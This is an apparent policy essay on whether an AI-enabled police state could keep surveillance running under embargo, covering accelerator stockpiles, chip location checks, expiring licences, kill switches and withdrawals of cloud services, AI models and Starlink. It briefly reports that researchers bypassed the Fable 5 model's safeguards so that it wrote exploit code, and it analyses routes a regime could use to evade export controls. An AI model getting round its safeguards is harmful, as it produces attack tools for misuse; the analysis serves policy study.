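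Drones would be at the greatest risk in an uprising. A regime might have 8,000, need at least 4,000, and fly each one nine times a day to watch the crowds. If people with nets, stones and shotguns bring down one drone in every 100 flights, the regime loses about 9 per cent of its fleet a day. By the same arithmetic that gave 7.7 years at 9 per cent a year, the fleet would fall to 4,000 in 7.7 days, though an uprising that collapsed in three days would leave most of it intact. The regime would probably also need more than 4,000 that week, since that minimum was for quiet times. It therefore has to size its stock for the worst month it expects, and an average loss rate does little to predict that month's losses.

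Accelerators would barely notice a riot outside, unless it cut off their electricity.

Other parts deteriorate even when unused. Grease hardens and rubber seals crack. Even well-stored batteries would lose nearly a fifth of their capacity in five years. Five years' supply for the imagined drone fleet is about 164,000 batteries, and the regime would have to keep them all cool and check their charge. It would do better to keep buying batteries and use the oldest first, but it couldn't keep buying them under an embargo.

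### The scarcest essential part

A stockpile lasts only until the first essential item runs out, and the same limit applies when mechanics swap parts between drones. If a regime had 23 years of accelerators, six years of cooling pumps and one year of drone batteries, its drones would start going out of service after one year.

A foreign government that wanted to hurt the regime would therefore look for the item that would run out first and has no substitute. It might not be able to identify that item, because the regime would keep its stock figures secret and could use its last month of unrestricted trade to buy whatever it was shortest of.

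China's AI chip industry is the best real case. Huawei's Ascend 910C consists mainly of processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei had 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and SMIC was making more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues concluded in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that memory would limit production. They forecast that Chinese factories could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with the roughly 2 million stacks they expected from CXMT, China's main memory maker.

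Beijing evidently agreed about the shortage. In trade talks, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Production in 2026 was much higher than that forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips. About half of them use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and Huawei markets that version for reading prompts, which depends less on memory speed. Another 430,000 rely on what was left of the old stockpile and on memory smuggled in 2025. A missing part therefore sets a hard limit only until engineers find a way to do without it, as they did here by accepting half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. A police state that mainly wanted to read transcripts could manage quite well with the slower-memory version.

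### What China bought before the controls

Chinese companies had enough warning of new U.S. export rules to start stockpiling chips in advance. *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules* (Shilov, August 2024) cites a Reuters report that Huawei, Baidu and Tencent were building up stocks of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers had provided around 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

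The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, out of a total of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. They put China's total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI gives a compatible estimate of more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million chips. TrendForce, reporting on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says Huawei judged that it had stored enough HBM for a year's production.

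China also stockpiled chipmaking machinery. CXMT bought years' worth in 2024 because it expected a ban that never came. Patel and colleagues add that Japanese and Dutch controls often follow American ones after six months, if at all, and that Chinese chipmakers use the delay to place rush orders.

Epoch AI expects the stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026, only about two years after the controls. It is hard to replace because no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Epoch AI, however, assumes that Chinese suppliers can provide enough for some 240,000 Ascend chips this year.

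The stockpile of 13 million memory stacks lasted only two years because China was expanding, and Huawei used the memory to build new accelerators as fast as it could. Those 1.6 million accelerators still work. If 3 per cent fail each year, China will lose about 48,000 in the first year. A regime that only had to replace broken chips could have made the same stockpile last for decades, provided it had a factory to assemble the replacements and the stored parts did not deteriorate.

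Most small states have no such factory, so loose memory and dies would be useless to them. They would have to store finished accelerators, preferably in complete servers with spare fans and power supplies, and keep them at home. The Business Times reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the buyers' own government in Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. A foreign government could also hold up a regime's reserve if it were left in a port abroad.

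For a small regime, the time it has to prepare matters more than the size of its order. A shipment of 1,850 accelerators would fill only a few lorries, so it is less likely to attract attention than the seven million stacks of memory in a month that did. A ruler who planned to take power could have the country's telecoms company buy the accelerators years in advance, supposedly for some harmless purpose. One who took power suddenly would start with whatever the country's banks, universities and cloud companies already had.

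### Falling behind abroad and losing control at home

Most of the debate about Chinese chips concerns whether China can keep up with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The comparison with Nvidia is mostly irrelevant to domestic repression, because the amount of speech to monitor doesn't grow when Nvidia releases a better chip. The imagined regime could do all its listening with the H100, which went on sale in 2022, and DeepSeek models that anyone can download. Huawei's output for 2026, though poor compared with Nvidia's, equals about 880,000 H100s on paper, or more than 400 times what that regime needs. An embargo could leave a country years behind in AI research without stopping its ruler from monitoring everyone's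 phone calls.

The gap would matter if the regime's enemies had the newer technology. A foreign army with better drones and targeting would raise the minimum hardware far beyond police needs. Opponents at home could also raise it by using a newer foreign model to find holes in the regime's software or to flood its listening system with artificial speech. If one resident in ten left an AI talking on the phone all day, the speech to transcribe would rise from 5 million hours a day to 28.5 million. The regime could respond by ordering phone companies to limit call times, which needs no chips.

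## Can a supplier disable chips it has already sold?

The estimates of how long a stockpile would last assume that accelerators work until they break. If the maker could switch them off from abroad, a regime might lose its whole stock within days, however many spares it had. Nobody has shown that any AI chip on sale has such a switch, and Nvidia's chief security officer denied in August 2025 that its chips do (*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). But Nvidia can already estimate which country some of its chips are in, and a member of Congress wants future chips to stop working without a valid licence.

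### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification can start with a ping, a short message sent to the chip from a landmark, which is a server at a known place. The chip replies at once and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would not work, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

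In an invented example, a chip has an export licence for Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the message has to go out and back, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km

Signals in glass fibre cover only about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is probably within 400 km of Singapore. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, or on the mainland, which is farther still.

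A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,750 km, an area that includes southern China and all of Malaysia, so it might be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The check can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but not that it is somewhere else, and it needs landmarks close to the data centres.

The equipment is cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls them, would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have already demonstrated a basic version on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system would take about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

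The check matters to an AI-ruled state mainly if its chips arrive through another country, because a regime that bought them openly and keeps them in its own data centres would always pass.

### Proving which chip replied

A landmark server that only timed replies would locate whichever computer answered, which might not be the chip in question. Attestation makes the chip prove its identity. The manufacturer stores a different secret key in each chip. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature. The number is new each time, so replaying an old answer fails. A chip can also sign a record of its firmware, so the server can tell whether the firmware has been changed.

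Attestation gives the supplier a little more power than the location check does, because the supplier could refuse updates or online services to one chip while still serving the others. The chip itself would keep working, though, and a police force could still use it to transcribe phone calls.

### A licence that runs out

An operating licence, a digital permit with an expiry date signed by the manufacturer or a government, would let the supplier stop the chip. After that date, the chip would run slowly or not start until its owner obtained a new permit. Unlike an off signal, which has to reach the chip, a licence would expire even if the chip had no outside connection.

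Suppose the imagined regime that needs 1,850 accelerators has bought 3,700, all with 90-day licences whose renewal dates are spread evenly. If the supplier stops renewing them, about 41 chips stop working every day, and the regime falls below its minimum after 45 days. If the chips needed no licences and the regime lost 3 per cent of them a year, it would stay above the minimum for 23 years. Keeping half the chips in a warehouse would not help, because their licences would expire there too. This assumes that the regime has no unlicensed chips and can't defeat the lock.

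| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification by delay | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia software can estimate a chip's country | Evidence that a chip is in an approved area |
| Attestation | In products | Proof of which chip is replying |
| Expiring operating licence | Proposal for AI chips | The ability to stop a chip by doing nothing |

Some GPU software already has expiring licences. Nvidia sells a program for sharing one GPU between several users, and performance drops if the program cannot find a valid licence. But an owner can use the chip without that program, whereas the proposed licences would apply to the chip itself.

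### What Nvidia tracks now

Nvidia introduced its tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data on the GPUs' temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. The software works on the H100 and later generations but includes attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

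Data-centre managers can use the program to find idle or failing machines, and it can also help show where the machines are. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

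Nvidia went further on 30 November, days before senators questioned its chief executive about chips that had reached China. It announced that some overseas AI cloud providers would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1 per cent of the 8 to 10 million chips that the DIGITIMES forecast implies Nvidia will ship in 2027.

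Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, named no penalties for companies that fail to comply. The rule is for cloud companies, so it might not cover a regime that ran its own servers. Even if it did, Nvidia could not use Fleet Intelligence to stop the chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports Nvidia's assurance that the program only reads information from the chips and does not change how they run.

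### The Chip Security Act and Foster's next bill

The Chip Security Act would make some of this a legal duty. Its original text, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The techniques had to be "feasible and appropriate" at that date, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

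The bill is now in the annual defence package, which is not yet law. The administration had discussed the three chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The version in the package would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, Eastland reports. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or pings. Pings are the hardest of these to evade, and a September study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest too, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. American prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived inspectors with dummy servers.

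The Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. They could prosecute the seller or refuse the buyer's next order. The Act would do little about a ruler who bought his chips while his country was an approved destination, since the chips would still be where the seller had agreed to send them. It would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so stronger measures could follow.

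Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting to a network.

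How much hold this gives a foreign supplier depends largely on that last condition. A regime could run a chip offline for as long as it lasted if the chip needed a licence only to go online. But if the chip needed a licence to start, and the licence expired every few months, the regime would have to stay on good terms with whoever issued it.

### The dispute over kill switches

The best-known argument for such controls is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They propose building security features into AI chips so that governments can enforce rules after a sale instead of relying only on export bans. Many of these features already exist, since phones use similar ones to block unauthorised software. But Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that the features would need strengthening to withstand attack by a government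 that has the chips.

Later researchers developed the idea into flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A secure processor would sit with the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant case and enforce rules that its designers could update. With such a processor in place, adding location checks would probably take less than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because the chip would obey the rules wherever it was. This would probably need new chips, because the H100's protection against reverting to older firmware is unlikely to be secure enough.

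Nvidia objects to any control that can disable a chip without its user's consent. In an August 2025 statement, the company calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and the government's access discouraged people from using it.

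Nvidia's strongest argument is the danger of a single point of failure. Someone who stole the key that signs the licences, or blocked the service that renews them, might be able to stop many chips at once, and Nvidia points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its GPUs. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring licences only for the most advanced chips. The Clipper comparison is weaker, because a licence that the buyer knows about doesn't have to give anyone access to the buyer's data. The parking-brake comparison is accurate, but when the customer is a police state, the purpose of the licence is to let others stop the chips.

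The chip industry's doubts about feasibility mostly concern tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that Nvidia's engineers and other representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that this would mean deploying the technology before Congress could require it.

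Nvidia now offers tracking as a product, Fleet Intelligence, which has weakened the industry's argument. But it works with customers who cooperate, so it is little evidence of how well tracking would work on those who don't.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip and demanded documents. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied the accusation, and Beijing has never published proof. But Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because the White House had endorsed exploring location features that month and Foster had already announced his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting.

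A supplier can lose customers merely because they suspect it could disable their chips. CSIS expects companies in countries such as France and Israel to benefit if buyers come to associate American chips with built-in enforcement. Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that other countries could not verify that the United States had no backdoor into the chips, and would therefore invest in their own. A ruler who expected a dispute with Washington would have more reason than most buyers to switch suppliers, even if the other chips were worse.

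Vipra also warns that governments would extend the controls to stop any computing they found inconvenient. If the ruler came to power in the supplier country, a system designed to restrain an AI-ruled state abroad would give him a hold over every country that used the licensed chips.

### Tractors, trains, chipmaking machines and fighter jets

Manufacturers have built remote locks into other machines. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian soldiers had taken almost $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, and then found they could not start it because someone had locked it remotely. CNN's account came from an unnamed local businessman, who thought the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

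Some trains made by the Polish company Newag had a software lock that needed no remote signal. A repair company that could not get the trains to start hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector, who managed to unlock them. In December 2023 the group announced that the software stopped some trains from running after they had stood for days at a workshop belonging to a competitor of Newag, which it identified by GPS coordinates. Newag denied responsibility. A regime with good engineers might also be able to unlock its chips, although the makers of AI chips protect their firmware much better.

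There is less evidence about chipmaking machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody is known to have used such a feature, and outsiders have not been able to test the claim. TSMC's chairman had warned in 2022 that an invader could not run the factories without foreign materials, spare parts and software.

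In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid to Ukraine, a rumour spread in Europe that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, has a kill switch. The Pentagon office in charge of the aircraft and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, both denied it, and no evidence for it has emerged. But foreign air forces do depend on the United States for parts, software updates and some of the data that the jet uses to recognise enemy radars. Without these, an F-35 could still take off, but it would become less effective in combat and harder to repair.

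The tractors are the closest of these cases to a foreign government stopping a regime's machines. Accelerators would be harder to stop this way. A modern tractor has its own mobile link to the manufacturer, but a server connects through its owner's network, and the owner can disconnect it.

### Old chips and isolated data centres

A regime could block pings and off signals from abroad by isolating its data centres from the internet, and it would lose little by doing so. Its phone exchanges and cameras are inside the country, so recordings can reach the chips over domestic lines, and the models need no internet connection once someone has copied them onto the servers.

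The supplier would notice that the chips had stopped replying. If it was selling in batches, as the United States does with the Emirates, it could hold back the next batch until they replied again. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check, which also works on offline chips. Officials would pick chips at random by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Both methods work only while the regime still wants something from the supplier. After a complete break, it could refuse to send the chips.

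Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle. A manufacturer can write new firmware that adds a location check, but the owner generally has to install it, and a ruler preparing for a break has no reason to. An expiring licence would work in an isolated data centre, but only on chips designed to require one. Some critics of the Chip Security Act's timetable note that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. That would give a regime time to buy older chips before the licensed ones went on sale. If the imagined regime bought a double stock of H100s today, it might not need a licensed chip for many years.

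The supplier's power would grow as those older chips failed, or sooner if the regime needed newer ones to keep up with its enemies. Even then, a government with physical access to the hardware, skilled engineers and plenty of time might bypass the licence lock. But the lock would not have to hold for ever, since in the 90-day illustration the regime would run short of accelerators unless it defeated the lock within 45 days.

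## What happens when foreign cloud services and AI models are withdrawn?

A company can stop a service that runs on its own servers even if it built no off switch into the customer's hardware. In June 2026 the US government made an American AI developer cut off every foreign user of its two newest models.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

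On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

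The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the US Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited both a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

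Both grounds are open to challenge. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export, and companies had relied on that since. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to make internet companies shut other states out. Export law may now fill that gap for AI models, if the courts accept the department's reading.

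On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The measure therefore won concessions from an American company, not from any foreign government.

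Users still had many other models available. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which already answered the requests that Fable 5 refused. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit in the Amazon report, and all eight reproduced it. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. The test covered only a narrow task, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually capable at it. But the result suggests that a foreign user who wanted routine security work done could have continued that evening with a model that an American order could not withdraw.

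The models had also been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on them. That makes the case weak evidence of how much a cut-off hurts, though it is good evidence of how fast a government can act.

### An intelligence unit and a refinery lose Microsoft

Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence had long relied on Microsoft services before it lost some of them in 2025. In August that year the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. This is the closest known case to the imagined regime's listening system. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, but it left the ministry's other contracts in place.

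By then the unit had apparently moved its data. The Guardian reported that the unit had taken up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. That speed is plausible, because a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy 8,000 terabytes in about seven and a half days.

When Microsoft withdrew its services, the unit lost a supplier but probably kept its recordings, because the journalists had given it seven weeks' warning and a competitor sold much the same service. An order from the US government would have been harder to escape this way, since it could have covered Amazon and Google too.

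Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, got much less warning. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to data stored with Microsoft, although neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and went to court in Delhi on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later.

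Nayara's refinery kept running throughout, though it had to cut output, mainly because tanker owners and buyers were wary of the sanctions. Losing email for eight days was a nuisance, since the pumps and furnaces don't need it. A police force that sent every camera image to a foreign cloud for identification would have lost its main function on the first day.

Nayara could also sue Microsoft in a country where Microsoft does a great deal of business. An isolated ruler might control his courts completely, but Microsoft might have no assets in his country for them to seize.

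### Russian troops lose Starlink

Satellite internet provides the best evidence of how a cut-off affects people who use a service to fight. SpaceX's Starlink connects small dishes to satellites in low orbit. Ukraine has hundreds of thousands of these terminals. Russia has never officially had any, but its troops got them through third countries and registered them to front men (Kolomychenko, 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*). By the end of 2025, some Russian attack drones carried them too. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, this extended the reach of small attack drones and put more of Ukraine's supply roads in danger.

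SpaceX and Ukraine then agreed on a whitelist. Ukrainian users registered their terminals on one of two government platforms, and SpaceX shut down those that weren't registered. It also made terminals in Ukraine disconnect above 90 km/h, so most attack drones could no longer use them. The institute dates the first blocking to 1 February, while the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) says unregistered terminals were cut off on 5 February.

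Losing Starlink hurt Russian forces at once. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reports that by 6 February Russian soldiers were publicly asking for money to buy radio links. Two days later a source in the Ukrainian general staff claimed that Russia was attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine has a strong motive to exaggerate this, but the appeals for money came from Russians, and the Institute for the Study of War also judged that the block had disrupted Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit.

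The Russians tried to get back onto the network by recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for them. They also returned to their earlier systems, mainly military radio and fibre-optic cable laid behind the front. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and worse coordination, but no collapse of command.

A Ukrainian drone commander thought Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. He seems to have been roughly right. In late June, nearly five months after the block, the institute judged that Russian forces were changing how they used drones but had not yet adapted successfully, according to 24 Канал's *Потеря Starlink для россиян играет на руку Украине*. In July a Ukrainian colonel said the Starlink problems had not become critical for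 the Russians in his sector. They were using mobile-phone networks and chains of radio relays, and had begun moving some users to Rassvet, a new Russian satellite system not yet at full capacity, according to Censor.NET's *Russians use "Rubikon" and "Rassvet" to bypass communication problems*. The colonel's view carries some weight because it ran against his own side's interest.

A police state would probably find it easier to do without satellites than the Russian army did, because it polices its own cities, where it controls the telephone exchanges, cables and mobile masts. It might still need Starlink in deserts and mountains, or if rebels destroyed the masts.

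SpaceX was able to cut off the Russians without cutting off the Ukrainians next to them because it had a list of approved terminals. Anthropic had no list of its customers' nationalities, so it had to shut out Americans along with foreigners. A government that wants to cut off only one regime would do well to have such a list ready beforehand.

### Ukraine's drones hit a speed limit

Ukraine came under the same kind of pressure in October 2026. On 14 October its drones began to lose their connection above 160 km/h, and several operations failed, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The drones carried terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, which caused far more serious trouble, and a day later it rose again. SpaceX imposed the restriction without warning, at the request of the White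 House, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

In this case, the United States could tighten or ease its pressure from one day to the next. An arms embargo, by contrast, takes months to hurt, and a government can't undo the damage in a day. Quick reversal is valuable in bargaining because the target can expect relief soon after it gives way. It is less clear what Washington wanted from each change, and Meduza could not establish how the White House was making its decisions.

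Even the milder limit affected Ukrainian operations. Ukraine had retaken 277 square kilometres north of Lyman in an offensive called Vivaldi and was relying on drones to hold the new line. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) reports that on 22 October those drones were still losing their satellite link above about 160 km/h. Ukraine also used the link to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. A month after the first restriction, *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) found that Ukraine still could not easily give up the service.

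The Ukrainian and Russian armies both came to depend on Starlink because it was better than anything they could build. Ukraine knew for years that its access could be cut off and had a strong motive to prepare, but it kept using the service while it was available. A ruler might do the same with a foreign AI model, even if he understood the risk well.

### The American rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives certain customers more than a set amount of computing.

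The department measures the amount in total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, this is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP, and

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre crosses the limit with 758 H100s, or with 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

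An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. According to Holland & Knight, a chip supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer in a permitted country is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. If the data centre refuses to name its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew.

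Operators who were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). Their tenants have that time to copy their data and look for another provider. Anthropic's withdrawal was faster, taking effect the same day.

The rule would not apply to an AI-ruled state outside the listed countries until the United States added it to the list. The limit would inconvenience a listed regime but not stop it. The imagined regime needs about 1,850 H100s, including some 800 for listening. It could stay within the law by renting fewer than 758 from each of three unconnected data centres, provided they had no other large customers from the listed countries.

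The rule also does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have never left the country. (American sanctions on Iran or North Korea forbid most services to those countries anyway.) Companies can also keep renting unlimited computing to recommend products, posts or videos, if the supplier reports it. A surveillance system would not honestly qualify, though ranking people by their past behaviour uses a similar technique.

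The rule may not survive in its present form. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for all of it. Congress has been considering a bill to grant power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it. The rule does not define "remote access" and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It would not stop a Chinese cloud company from renting out Huawei chips in China to a friendly foreign police force.

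### Replacing a foreign model with an open one

What a regime loses in a withdrawal depends on which parts of the system it holds in its own buildings.

| What the regime uses | What stops at once | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model on the developer's servers | All use of the model | The regime's own copies of its data |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | The computing | The model file and any data it has copied |
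| A disconnected cloud product on its own servers | Updates and support | The installed software and models |
| An open-weight model on its own accelerators | Nothing | Everything except new versions |

More of the system survives a withdrawal with each row down the table. Open-weight models can replace a withdrawn model, but they still need chips to run on. A ruler who had bought access to a closed model and owned no accelerators could download a substitute within a day but would have no hardware to run it.

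If the ruler owned the chips, he could switch quickly to a model run on them. Most free programs for running models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so programmers often need to change little more than the address their software sends requests to. They would then have to test the new model on real calls in the local language and rewrite any instructions that no longer worked. For a police system with thousands of users, a few weeks of disruption seems a reasonable guess.

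A ruler who replaced a withdrawn closed model with an open one would get a somewhat weaker model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. The two estimates use different measures, so the gap may not have closed as much as they suggest, and it may have changed in the year since. Published tests also tend to overstate the ability of models whose developers have tuned them for those tests.

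A lag of a year hardly matters for most repression, since the imagined regime can eavesdrop using DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. The lag matters more in cyber defence, because the regime's enemies may have the newest model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Foreign governments can't do much about models already published. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on one disk, and copies exist all over the world. Governments could ask developers to stop publishing new models, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so that would require Beijing's agreement. The United States has been loosening its controls on model weights. The November rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of advanced closed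 models, though Washington had already stopped enforcing it.

### A foreign cloud in the regime's own basement

Microsoft also sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that runs on servers in the customer's own building, to customers who worry about losing access. Since February 2026 it has been able to work without a connection to Microsoft, and the company has added Foundry Local, which runs large AI models on the same machines, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance, local productivity and AI*. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft scheduled Foundry Local's general release for November. Microsoft is aiming these products mainly at European governments, which have become nervous about depending on American companies.

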